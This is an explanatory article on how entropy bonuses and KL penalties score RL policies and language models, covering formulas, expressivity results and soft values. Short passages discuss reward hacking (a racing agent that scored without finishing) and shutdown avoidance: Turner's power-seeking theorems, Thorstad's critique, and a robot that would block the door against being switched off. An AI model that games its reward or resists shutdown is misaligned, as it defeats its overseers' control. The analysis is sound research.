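# Entropy bonuses and KL penalties: objectives that score the policy itself

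## What does it mean to score a policy and not only its outcomes?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by collecting reward. Its designer writes down an objective, a number for the agent to make as large as possible. In the simplest case, that number depends only on what happens, such as whether the agent wins a game or delivers a parcel. Many objectives used in practice also depend on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. Two agents can then do the same thing, with the same result, and get different scores because one was almost certain to do it and the other had only a 50% chance of doing it.

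The two most common terms of this kind are the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for spreading its probability over many actions, and the KL penalty, which lowers its score when its action probabilities differ from those of a fixed reference policy. Entropy bonuses are common in simulated robot control, while KL penalties are best known from training language models on human ratings. Both are called policy-level terms because a designer computes them from the agent's action probabilities rather than from the actions' outcomes.

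### States, actions and returns

The state of a delivery robot in a building is everything about its current situation that affects what happens next, such as its location, its battery charge and the parcels it carries. An action is something the robot can do in that state. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A policy can be deterministic, meaning that it assigns probability 1 to a single action in every state, but it doesn't have to be.

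Each step brings a reward r, a number that depends on the state and the action. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. The policy affects how likely each trajectory is, but so do the starting state and chance events in the environment. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. For tasks that never end, this sum can be infinite. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual remedy, a discounted sum, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

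A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this case is unusually simple because the current state and action fully determine the next state (the model appends the token to the text) and the return depends only on the finished text.

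### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the action probabilities in one state,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the available actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. An even split between two actions has entropy log 2, about 0.693 nats, and a 90/10 split has 0.325. Four equally likely actions give 1.386. In general k equally likely actions give log k, which is the most that any distribution over k actions can have. Entropy takes no account of what the actions are. A robot that wavers evenly between two identical doors has the same entropy as one that wavers evenly between braking and accelerating.

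KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions. For a policy π and a reference policy π0,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a)),

which is the average, over the actions that π takes, of the logarithm of how much likelier π makes them than π0 does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If π splits 90/10 and π0 splits 50/50, the divergence is 0.368 nats. Swap the two and it is 0.511. The figures differ because the average runs over the first distribution's choices, so an action that the first distribution rarely takes hardly counts.

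The difference is much larger at the extremes. Suppose π always takes the first of two actions, while π0 takes each half the time. Then KL(π‖π0) is log 2, or 0.693 nats, but KL(π0‖π) is infinite because π0 takes the second action half the time and π never does. A penalty on KL(π‖π0) is therefore modest when the agent drops much of what the reference does, but infinite when the agent does anything the reference never does. A penalty on KL(π0‖π) would instead be infinite if the agent dropped any of the reference's actions altogether, but not if it only added new ones.

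The KL divergence grows slowly as the reference probability of an action falls, provided it stays above zero. Raising an action's probability from 0.01 under the reference to 0.5 under the policy gives a divergence of 1.61 nats. If the reference probability were one in a million, ten thousand times smaller, the divergence would be 6.21 nats.

### The two objectives

With an entropy bonus of weight α, the agent maximises

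E[ Σ ( r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ],

and with a KL penalty of weight β it maximises

E[ Σ ( r_t − β KL(π(·|s_t)‖π0(·|s_t)) ) ].

Here E is the average over the trajectories that π produces, and the sums run over time steps t. The first is the objective of *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a widely used algorithm for continuous control. The second appears, with discounting, in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017). Kwa and colleagues average the divergence over the visited states, whereas Schulman, Chen and Abbeel sum it. For trajectories of equal length, this difference only rescales β.

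In *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023) put the entropy bonus inside the reward for a single step, which becomes r(s,a) − α log π(a|s). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is larger for less probable actions. With α = 1, it is 0.69 for an action that the policy takes half the time and 4.61 for one that it takes one time in a hundred. Its average over the policy's own choices is α times the entropy. This term can change even when the state, the action and the consequences stay the same, because it depends on how likely the agent was to do something else.

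The weights α and β convert nats into units of reward. At β = 0.5, moving the policy one nat further from the reference improves the objective only if it adds more than half a unit of reward. As α goes to zero, the objective becomes ordinary reward maximisation. When α is very large, reward hardly matters, and in a single choice the best policy is close to uniform. Over many steps, the agent can also raise its total entropy by choosing which states to visit, so the best policy need not be uniform in each state. A very large β keeps the policy close to the reference π0. A β near zero gives nearly ordinary reward maximisation, except that for any β above zero the policy still cannot take actions that have zero probability under π0.

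### The best policy for a single choice

When there is only one choice to make, the best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. The agent picks a distribution π to maximise

Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π0).

Define a candidate policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(a)/β) and dividing by whatever makes the results sum to 1:

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(a) exp(r(a)/β).

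Schulman and colleagues prove that this candidate is optimal in a few lines. Take logarithms of the definition and rearrange to get r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β log Z. Put that in place of r(a) in the objective. The log π0 terms cancel, and what remains is

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy and β log Z is its score.

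This operation is called exponential tilting. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) adds that the formula holds only if the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is finite, which is always true when there are finitely many actions or the reward has an upper bound. According to Dymetman, Kappen and Todorov reached the formula separately in control theory in the 2000s, Ziebart derived the entropy version in 2010, and researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered it.

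The entropy bonus is a special case of the KL penalty, in which the reference policy π0 gives each of k actions probability 1/k. Then KL(π‖π0) = log k − H(π), as the 90/10 split above confirms: 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Subtracting β times the divergence from the objective is therefore the same as adding β times the entropy and subtracting β log k, a constant that does not affect which policy is best. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, note the same equivalence for distributions in general. The equivalence requires a fixed set of actions. If k changes from state to state and the agent can influence which states it reaches, log k is no longer constant.

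Conversely, Grytskyy and colleagues observe that a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a change to the ordinary reward, which adds β log π0(a|s) for each action. This added term is never positive, and it is heavily negative for actions that the reference policy seldom takes. Since it depends on the reference and not on π, only the entropy part of a KL penalty scores the agent's own probabilities.

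If two actions earn the same reward, an entropy bonus makes them equally likely in a single choice, while a KL penalty preserves the ratio of their probabilities in the reference. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) emphasise the latter property for language models in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. For example, if the base model writes one correct proof three times as often as another, a model trained optimally with a KL penalty will too.

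### Two actions, two references

Suppose one action earns reward 1 and the other earns 0, and let β = 0.5. Tilting multiplies the better action's reference probability by exp(2), about 7.39, and leaves the other's unchanged before normalization. If the reference policy is 50/50, the odds go from 1:1 to 7.39:1, so the better action gets probability 0.881. If the reference policy gives the better action probability 0.01, the odds go from 1:99 to 7.39:99, and its probability rises to about 0.07.

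The second agent stops so early because going further would lower its score. With the 50/50 reference, copying the reference scores 0.5, always taking the better action scores 0.653 after the penalty, and the tilted policy scores 0.717. With the 0.01 reference, copying scores 0.01 and the tilted policy scores 0.031. Always taking the better action would score −1.30, because its KL divergence from the reference is log 100, or 4.61 nats, and the penalty subtracts half a unit per nat.

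The outcome depends on β as much as on the reference:

| β | Factor on the better action, exp(1/β) | Its probability from a 50/50 reference | Its probability from a 0.01 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.525 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.622 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.881 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.999 | 0.996 |

When the reference gives the better action a probability of 0.01, the best policy chooses that action half the time at β of about 0.22. By β = 0.1, the reference's low probability has almost no effect. The value of β matters only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged.

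### When the reward is not what anyone wants

Researchers have added these terms for three reasons. The first is to make agents explore more widely, a benefit Haarnoja and colleagues report for entropy bonuses. The second is to keep learning stable, often by limiting how far each update moves the policy from the one that gathered the data. The third is to keep an agent close to behaviour that people already trust, in case the reward is wrong.

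Explaining the last purpose requires three more terms: the proxy reward U, which the agent optimises; the true utility G, which is what its designers want; and the error X, which is the gap between them, so that U = G + X. When training language models, U is typically the output of a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings, and G is how good the response really is. Kwa and colleagues assume that such a reward always contains some error, because data are limited and human raters have biases. They also cite an example from Clark and Amodei (2016), in which an agent trained on a racing video game got a high score without finishing the course.

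In this setting, the KL penalty helps guard against errors in the reward model. The reward model was trained on text similar to what the base model writes, so its errors are hopefully small when the policy stays near the base model. Some training runs omit the explicit penalty, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the policy usually stays close to its starting point anyway, because training rarely runs to convergence.

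The two-action example shows when the hedge helps. Let the rewards of 1 and 0 be proxy rewards, and suppose the action with proxy reward 1 is harmful, with true utility −1 and an error of 2, while the other action has true utility 0 and no error. At β = 0.5, the agent with the 50/50 reference takes the harmful action 88 per cent of the time, and its expected true utility falls from −0.5 under the reference to −0.88. For the agent with the 0.01 reference, it falls only from −0.01 to −0.07. If the proxy was right instead, both agents behave the same way, because G does not appear in the tilting formula, and the second agent now passes up a good action 93 per cent of the time. A low reference probability therefore protects the agent if the action is rare because it is bad, but makes the agent miss a good action that is rare only because nobody had thought of it.

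## Can a policy-level term be rewritten as a utility over outcomes?

A policy-level term can't be rewritten as a utility over outcomes, at least not exactly. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility ranks its policies by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. That average is linear in the probabilities, but entropy isn't. Suppose a robot stands before two doors that both earn reward r. With an entropy bonus of weight α, choosing either door for certain scores r, while choosing by a fair coin toss scores r + α log 2. No choice of utilities for the two doors can reproduce that ranking, because an average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one.

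Looser translations can preserve the best policy, or even the full ranking of policies, but they don't use a single fixed utility function.

### The axiom that fails

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences over lotteries are equivalent to maximising some expected utility exactly when they satisfy a few axioms. The relevant axiom here, independence, requires anyone who prefers lottery L to lottery M to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same share of a third lottery N.

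The robot violates this. Let α = 1 and ignore the reward, which is the same for both doors. The fair coin scores 0.693 and "always left" scores 0, so the robot prefers the coin. Now mix each of them half and half with "always right". The coin becomes a policy that goes left a quarter of the time, which scores 0.562. "Always left" becomes the fair coin, which scores 0.693. The robot's preference has reversed, even though both policies were mixed with the same policy in the same proportion.

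Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) apply the theorem to whole trajectories in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They note that when only finitely many trajectories are possible, if no utility function can produce a given ranking of lotteries over trajectories, that ranking must violate either independence or continuity, the axiom that excludes sudden jumps in preference. Entropy is continuous, so the ranking it produces must violate independence.

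A KL penalty can also make a mixture score higher than either pure policy. Suppose two actions have equal reward and the reference policy chooses the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The penalty is zero for copying the reference, 0.105β for always taking the first action, and 2.303β for always taking the second. Since a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a fixed change to the ordinary reward, only the entropy part can't be rewritten as a utility over outcomes.

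Subramani and colleagues leave open whether an agent that violates independence is irrational, and remark that anyone who accepts the axioms may wonder what the more expressive objectives are for. The economist Mark Machina gave a well-known example in which violating independence seems reasonable. A mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Her defenders can reconcile this preference with expected utility by redescribing the outcomes, so that "the girl gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "the girl gets the treat because her mother picked her". This works for the robot only if the description of the outcome includes the probabilities with which the robot chose, and a utility function over such outcomes is still a policy-level term.

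### Deliberate randomness in economics

In economics, perturbed utility theories explain why people given the same choice twice often choose differently. They assume that a person picks choice probabilities p to maximise Σ p(a)u(a) − c(p), where c is a convex penalty. If c is −α times the entropy, this is the entropy-bonus objective, and the person gains from the randomising itself. The choice probabilities then follow the logit formula that economists fit to data on commuting and shopping.

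But the same logit formula also follows from a theory in which people don't value randomness. In this theory, each option's utility includes a random shock that the person sees but the economist doesn't, and the person always picks the option with the highest utility. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice frequencies are identical. So we can't tell from choice frequencies over a fixed set of options whether an agent values randomness.

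Rational inattention gives a third account. Here a person doesn't know which option is better and can gather information, but loses λ units of utility per nat of mutual information between the state of the world and the action. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that the best policy multiplies the person's average frequency of each action by exp(u/λ) and renormalises. This is exponential tilting of a reference policy that the person also chooses, since it consists of their own average action frequencies.

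Rational inattention and an entropy bonus give different predictions when there is nothing to learn. If a commuter's bus and train always take equally long, rational inattention makes the commuter indifferent between taking the bus every day and tossing a coin, because neither requires attention. An entropy bonus makes the commuter strictly prefer the coin. The bonus also depends on how actions are counted. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, and "red bus" and "blue bus" count as separate actions, the bonus favours choosing each of the three options a third of the time. The commuter then takes a bus two days in three, up from half, although no journey has changed. A KL penalty avoids this if its reference policy splits the old bus probability between the two colours. A utility over journeys avoids it because it doesn't depend on the colour of the bus.

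### A reward that moves with the policy

Programmers often implement a KL penalty by subtracting β log(π(a)/π0(a)) from the reward of each action. The resulting quantity, r − β log(π/π0), depends on π, the policy the agent is choosing. The penalty is therefore not just another reward, though this implementation makes it look like one.

One way to attempt the rewrite is to fix the penalty for each action at its value under the best policy, then treat the adjusted rewards as ordinary rewards. In the earlier example with rewards 1 and 0, β = 0.5 and a 50/50 reference, the best policy takes the better action with probability 0.881. At that policy, the adjusted rewards are 1 − 0.283 = 0.717 for the better action and 0 + 0.717 = 0.717 for the other. Because they are equal, an agent that maximised them would have no reason to prefer 0.881 to any other probability. The same happens with other rewards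 and other values of β, because substituting the tilting formula into r − β log(π/π0) gives the same value, β log Z, for every action.

Freezing the rewards at another policy is no better. At the reference policy the adjustment is zero, so the frozen rewards are 1 and 0, and the best response is always to take the first action. Freezing the rewards again at a policy that almost always takes the first action gives the other action a very large bonus, so the best response is to switch to that action.

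The implementation still works because the program recomputes the adjustment as the policy changes. It can even treat the adjustment as fixed for one small update, because the extra term from differentiating the π inside the logarithm is the average of the gradient of log π under π, which is always zero. The adjusted reward therefore gives the right direction for the next training step, even though it does not correctly state the goal.

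### Seventeen ways to write an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare how much 17 kinds of objective, which they call formalisms, can express. They define an environment as finite sets of states and actions, the transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states. An objective ranks all the policies in an environment. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can produce. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether the first formalism can express the second.

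Policy-level terms belong to a formalism called Regularised RL. Its objective is the discounted sum of R − αF[π(s)], where F can be any function of the action probabilities in the current state. F depends only on those probabilities, so it has the same value in any two states where they are the same. An entropy bonus fits this definition directly. A KL penalty fits if its β log π0(a|s) part is counted as ordinary reward. The reference policy must then give every action some probability, because rewards in this formalism must be finite.

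Regularised RL can express everything that ordinary discounted rewards can, since α can be set to zero. It can also express rankings that no function from trajectories to numbers can produce. The proof uses a starting state with two actions, A and B, which lead to different end states with equal returns. Subramani and colleagues take the regulariser F to be entropy with a positive α, which in their sign convention penalises mixing. Both deterministic policies then score the same, and every mixture scores less. But a function f on trajectories gives a policy that takes A with probability p the score p f(A) + (1 − p) f(B), so if the two deterministic policies score the same, every mixture must too. Reversing the sign turns the penalty into an entropy bonus, and the same argument shows that no such f can reproduce that ranking either.

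This holds for any function f of the complete trajectory, including the actions taken, so keeping a more detailed record of what happened doesn't help.

But Regularised RL isn't simply the more powerful choice. Subramani and colleagues prove that it and four other formalisms can each express a ranking that the remaining four cannot:

| Formalism | What determines a policy's score |
|---|---|
| Regularised RL | Discounted rewards and a function of the action probabilities |
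| Reward machines | Rewards that depend on a finite memory of the past |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a logical formula about the run comes true |
| Limit average rewards | Average reward per step in the long run |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | Any function of the expected discounted return |

The last entry can reproduce an entropy bonus when there are two actions, but not when there are three. If one of two actions has a reward of 1 and the other 0, the expected return equals the probability of the first action, and the entropy is a function of that probability. With three actions, whatever the rewards, some other policy has the same expected return as the uniform policy. Any function of expected return must therefore score the two policies equally, but the uniform policy has strictly higher entropy.

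Some formalisms can express all of Regularised RL. One assigns a number to each probability distribution over trajectories, instead of to each trajectory. This works because two policies that produce the same distribution must agree in every state they reach, so every policy-level term of this kind gives them the same score. Subramani and colleagues suspect that such general objectives can't be optimised efficiently, but they didn't study how hard any of the 17 formalisms is to optimise.

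This limits how useful these terms are for safety. Suppose two robots behave identically, except that one would block the door if someone came to switch it off. If nobody ever comes, both get the same entropy bonus and the same KL penalty.

### What the utility function takes as input

The choice of input matters even among ordinary utility functions. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed this for power-seeking, the tendency of agents with many different goals to gather resources or avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) explains that their 2021 theorems concern optimal agents in finite environments. The rewards that any reward function assigns to states can be shuffled among those states. If one action leads to a region containing a relabelled copy of the region that another action leads to, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger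 region as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

Turner later extended the argument from states to histories. A simpler version of his example uses a keypad with four keys and a screen that shows the last key pressed. The agent presses ten times. If its first press is key 1, the screen goes blank and stays blank, though the agent can keep pressing keys. Compare starting with key 1 to starting with key 2, and shuffle a utility function with no ties:

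| What the utility depends on | Possibilities after key 1 | Possibilities after key 2 | Share of shuffles favouring key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Everything the agent saw | 1 | 262,144 | 262,144/262,145 |
| Everything it did and saw | 262,144 | 262,144 | 1/2 |

In the middle row, optimal behaviour overwhelmingly tends to avoid blanking the screen, because nine further presses give 4⁹ different things to see and a blank screen gives only one. This tendency disappears in the bottom row because the utility function there distinguishes sequences of presses even when they change nothing on the screen, and there are as many sequences after key 1 as after key 2. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for a typical utility over action-observation histories would look like random twitching.

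So the tendency to keep options open depends on choosing to ignore some differences. It can return if the ignored differences are the agent's idle actions, and it can vanish again if the designer makes the screen display every key pressed, including blank keys. Turner also dropped the assumption that any shuffle is a plausible goal. Real designers reward a few features, such as points scored or ore collected, and shuffling the weights on those features may not preserve the tendency. Suppose going left yields the feature values (−1, −1) and going right yields (1, 1). An agent with two negative weights goes left, and it still goes left if the weights are swapped.

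### Utilities over policies

Even the most detailed history leaves out how likely the agent was to act otherwise. Readers of Turner's argument therefore considered utilities that take the policy itself as input. Their motive was practical, since whether people can correct an agent depends on what it would do if they tried, and a record of one run in which nobody tried doesn't contain that information.

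They reasoned that the tendency to keep options open should disappear here as well. A policy and what the agent saw together determine what the agent did, at least when the policy is deterministic, so such utilities can make every distinction in the bottom row of the table. But a utility over final screens can be converted into a utility over policies by averaging over the screens each policy leads to. Some utilities over policies therefore favour keeping options open, and the unrestricted class is too wide to support many predictions.

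Entropy bonuses and KL penalties belong to this class, but a claim about most utilities over policies doesn't determine whether these two produce a tendency to keep options open. In the keypad example, all four keys still work after the screen goes blank, so both branches offer the same entropy, 1.386 nats per press. An agent with only an entropy bonus presses keys uniformly and blanks its own screen in a quarter of runs. If blanking the screen also locked the keypad, the bonus would discourage it, for reasons the next section explains. An agent with only a KL penalty copies its reference, so it presses key 1 first as often as the reference does, whether that is always or never.

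Shuffling is straightforward with finitely many outcomes, but there are infinitely many stochastic policies, so "most" needs a new definition. Randomly reassigning scores to policies would also almost never produce something like entropy, which gives similar policies similar scores and doesn't change when the actions are renamed.

Thorstad makes the same objection to Turner's original theorems. He argues that an agent maximises its own values, so we can infer little about what it will do from what it would do under shuffled values. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to write down the swapped values doesn't mean the person could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the available crimes creates more shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make this person more likely to commit one.

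Another of Thorstad's examples, Dreamland, shows how much the theorems depend on how outcomes are divided up. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem favours entering it. Thorstad argues that either designers can neutralise the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will regard counting sheep as much the same as being shut down, in which case the number of states was never a good guide. He also disputes the step from keeping options open to disempowering people, since "power" in the theorems only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are.

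In 2023, Turner wrote that his result on histories was correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because trained policies aren't optimal and a reward function mostly serves to update a network during training rather than to give it a goal. That doubt also limits what anyone can infer about a trained model from its entropy bonus or KL penalty, because the formulas describe the policy that would score best, which training may not reach.

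Thorstad's objection is weaker against a policy-level term that a designer has chosen. The term's formula is known, so nobody needs to guess it from a population of possible utilities, and one can work out what it favours in a given environment, as in the keypad calculation.

### The best policy as a Bayesian posterior

One of the looser translations treats the tilting formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Multiplying them and renormalising gives the posterior, which is the best policy. In the earlier two-action example with the 0.01 reference and β = 0.5, the calculation is the same as for a disease that one patient in a hundred has and a test result 7.39 times likelier in the sick than in the healthy. The best policy's probability of taking the action and the patient's probability of having the disease are both about 7 per cent.

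Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in 2022 that this is the better way to understand language-model training with a KL penalty. On their account, the base model is the prior, the reward provides evidence about which texts are good, and training approximates the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, so the model's outputs lose variety however well the training goes.

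For a single choice, this translation preserves the entire ranking of policies, not just the winner, because a policy scores lower the further it diverges from the posterior. But it doesn't supply a utility over outcomes. To make exp(r/β) a real likelihood, researchers in control as inference invent an event, "success", whose probability given an action is proportional to exp(r/β). An agent that maximised the probability of success would always take the action with the highest reward. That policy differs from the posterior, which gives the probability that the reference policy took each action, given that it succeeded.

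Reading the KL penalty as conditioning on success needs more care when the environment is random. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. With β = 1 and a 50/50 reference policy, the KL-penalised optimum takes the gamble 29 per cent of the time, because it uses only the gamble's expected reward of 0.1. Conditioning on success instead raises the gamble's probability to 99 per cent, because most successful runs are ones in which the gamble happened to succeed. The usual remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and fit only the policy. Language models don't have this problem, because chance affects neither the next state nor the reward once a token is chosen.

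### The penalty as an imagined opponent

A second translation keeps ordinary expected reward but uses many reward functions instead of one. Imagine an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action. The opponent may choose any Δ that satisfies

Σ π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

The KL-penalised score of a policy then equals its expected reward after the most damaging allowed subtraction:

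Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π0) = min Σ π(a) (r(a) − Δ(a)).

The opponent does the most damage by choosing Δ = β log(π/π0), which lowers the reward for actions the agent favours more than the reference does and raises it for those the agent favours less. The resulting reward is r − β log(π/π0), the quantity that couldn't serve as a fixed reward because it changes with the policy. At the optimum, the opponent's choice leaves the agent indifferent between its actions, as in the example above, where both have a value of 0.717.

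Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka proved a result of this kind in 2021 for a broad class of convex regularisers. In 2022, Brekelmans and colleagues described the allowed perturbations for KL penalties and several related divergences, including those that correspond to entropy bonuses. On this view, an entropy bonus is useful because a spread-out policy gives the opponent less to exploit.

The translation gives every policy the same score as before, so it also preserves their ranking. Under each possible reward function, a policy's expected reward is linear in its probabilities, as expected utility requires. The minimum of these expected rewards isn't linear, which allows a preference for mixing.

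It also guarantees that if the true utility is the proxy reward minus some allowed Δ, the agent's expected true utility is at least its penalised score. The Δ in the earlier example of a harmful action is not allowed. The proxy overstated that action by 2 and was right about the other. With β = 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.01, the sum in the opponent's constraint is 1.54, above the limit of 1, and the agent's true utility of −0.07 was below its penalised score of 0.03. Subtracting β times the logarithm of that sum from the penalised score restores a guarantee, but lowers the floor to −0.18. If errors only inflate the reward, the sum always exceeds 1, so the unadjusted guarantee never covers them.

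### Explaining one policy and stating an objective

Some ordinary reward function always makes a regularised agent's final policy optimal, but this doesn't help much, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. If the final policy is deterministic, a reward of 1 for each action it takes and 0 for any other makes it the only optimal policy in the states it reaches. No ordinary reward can do this if the policy randomises between actions, because those actions must then be equally good, and always taking one of them would also be optimal.

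A reward found this way also predicts little about behaviour in other situations. With α = 0.5, the robot at the two doors goes left half the time, which is consistent with a reward of zero for both doors. If the reward for the left door rises by 0.2, the robot with the entropy bonus goes left 60 per cent of the time, while an agent that maximises ordinary reward goes left every time. If a third door equal to the other two is added instead, the robot with the entropy bonus chooses each door a third of the time, but under the zero reward alone any mix of doors is equally good.

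Subramani and colleagues compare entire rankings of policies because training often stops short of the best policy, so an objective has to rank mediocre policies correctly too if it is to guide learning. With two equal doors and an entropy bonus, a robot that goes left 90 per cent of the time improves its score by going left 80 per cent of the time instead. A reward of zero explains the robot's final behaviour equally well, but would give it no reason to make that change.

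## Why does an entropy bonus favour states with many available actions?

An agent collects its entropy bonus at every step, so an action that leaves it more choices lets it collect more bonus later. In the keypad example, an agent with only an entropy bonus pressed key 1 first, blanking its screen, in a quarter of runs. Suppose key 1 also locked the keypad, so that the agent could only wait during the remaining nine steps. The agent would then press it first in about one in 786,000 runs, even though nobody had rewarded it for keeping the keypad unlocked.

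How strongly an entropy bonus favours states with many available actions follows from an equation for the soft value V(s), the highest expected sum of rewards and entropy bonuses from state s onwards.

### The soft Bellman equation

Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)].

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and γ is the discount factor, which can equal 1 if the task ends after a fixed number of steps. Q includes the entropy bonuses for all later choices, because V(s′) contains them, but not the bonus for the current choice.

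In state s the agent picks its action probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)).

This is the single-choice problem from the first section, with Q in place of the reward and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The same proof shows that the best policy is

π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α),

and that its score is α log Z(s). Written out in full,

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

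This is the soft Bellman equation. For an agent that maximises ordinary reward, V(s) = max Q(s,a), which depends only on the best action, whereas the soft value depends on every action. Suppose α = 0.5 and a state offers one action with Q = 1, so the state's value is 1. Adding a second action with Q = 1 raises the value to 1.347, and adding one with Q = 0 instead raises it to 1.063. Neither addition would change the value for a reward maximiser. With k actions, V(s) exceeds the best Q by at most α log k, and the difference is largest when all k actions are equally good.

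If the task has a last step, we can compute V by starting there and working backwards. If it never ends, V appears on both sides of the equation. For agents with no reward and γ below 1, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proves that applying the equation repeatedly leads to the same solution from any starting guess, and that no policy achieves a higher value than this solution.

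### Counting action sequences

The equation becomes a counting rule when there is no reward, every action has a certain result, and the task ends after a fixed number of steps without discounting. With one step left, Q is zero for every action, so V(s) = α log k, where k is the number of actions in s. With two steps left, Q(s,a) is α times the log of the number of actions in the next state, and exp(Q(s,a)/α) is simply that number. Summing over the first actions gives the number of two-step sequences. The same argument works for each earlier step, so

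V(s) = α log N(s),

where N(s) is the number of action sequences open from s until the end.

The best policy takes each action with probability N(s′)/N(s), the share of the remaining sequences that begin with that action. When these shares are multiplied along a complete sequence, the intermediate counts cancel and leave 1/N, so the agent follows each one equally often. Its choices in a single state can still be far from even. If one door leads to nine sequences and another to one, the agent takes the first door nine times in ten.

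When an action's outcome is random, Q averages V over the possible next states. V is the logarithm of the number of action sequences available from a state, so a gamble is worth the geometric mean of the numbers it might lead to. An even gamble between a state with 256 sequences and a dead end with one is worth the same as reaching a state with 16 for certain, whereas the ordinary average would be 128.5. An agent with an entropy bonus is therefore quite averse to gambles that might leave it stuck.

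### A reward on the left, options on the right

An agent may have to give up reward to reach states with more actions. Suppose it can go left or right at the first step. Going left gives a reward of 1 but leaves only one action at each of the next three steps. Going right gives no reward but leaves four actions at each of those steps.

After going left the agent collects no more entropy, so left is worth 1. After going right it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences, worth α log 64 = 3α log 4, or about 4.16α. Right is worth more once α exceeds 1/4.16, or about 0.24. At α = 0.5, right is worth 2.08 and the agent takes it with probability

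64 / (64 + e²) = 0.90.

The agent collects the only reward in the environment about one time in ten. Its policy is exactly optimal for its objective, so the low rate doesn't come from failing to find the reward. The objective assigns more than twice as much value to having 64 sequences available as it does to the reward.

Grytskyy and colleagues' agents maximise the average per step over an endless run, and their choice probabilities follow the same exponential rule. But a single reward of 1 or three steps with extra actions would not affect that average, so extra options attract these agents only if the agents can keep using them.

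### A bonus in the return and a bonus in the loss

Many training programs include something called an entropy bonus that doesn't create this pull. The difference lies in where the programmer adds it.

A typical policy-gradient algorithm makes each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. One version of the bonus, used in *Soft Actor-Critic*, increases that return by α times the entropy at every later step. If going right led to three steps with four available actions each, the algorithm credits the decision to go right with the entropy from those steps.

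The other version leaves the return unchanged and subtracts the entropy of the current action distribution from the training loss, the quantity that each update lowers. The update then spreads out the agent's action probabilities in the states it visited, but takes those states as given, so going right gets no credit for the actions it made available. A3C (2016) and PPO (2017), two widely used algorithms, add their bonus this way. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel call the loss version naive and the return version proper.

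In the left/right example, a bonus in the loss leaves the agent comparing a reward of 1 with a reward of 0 at the first step, plus the entropy of that one choice:

| α | Probability of going right, bonus in the return | Probability of going right, bonus in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Very large | 0.985 | 0.50 |

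At α = 0.5 the two agents behave in nearly opposite ways. When the entropy bonus is in the loss, even a huge α only makes the two options in the first choice equally likely.

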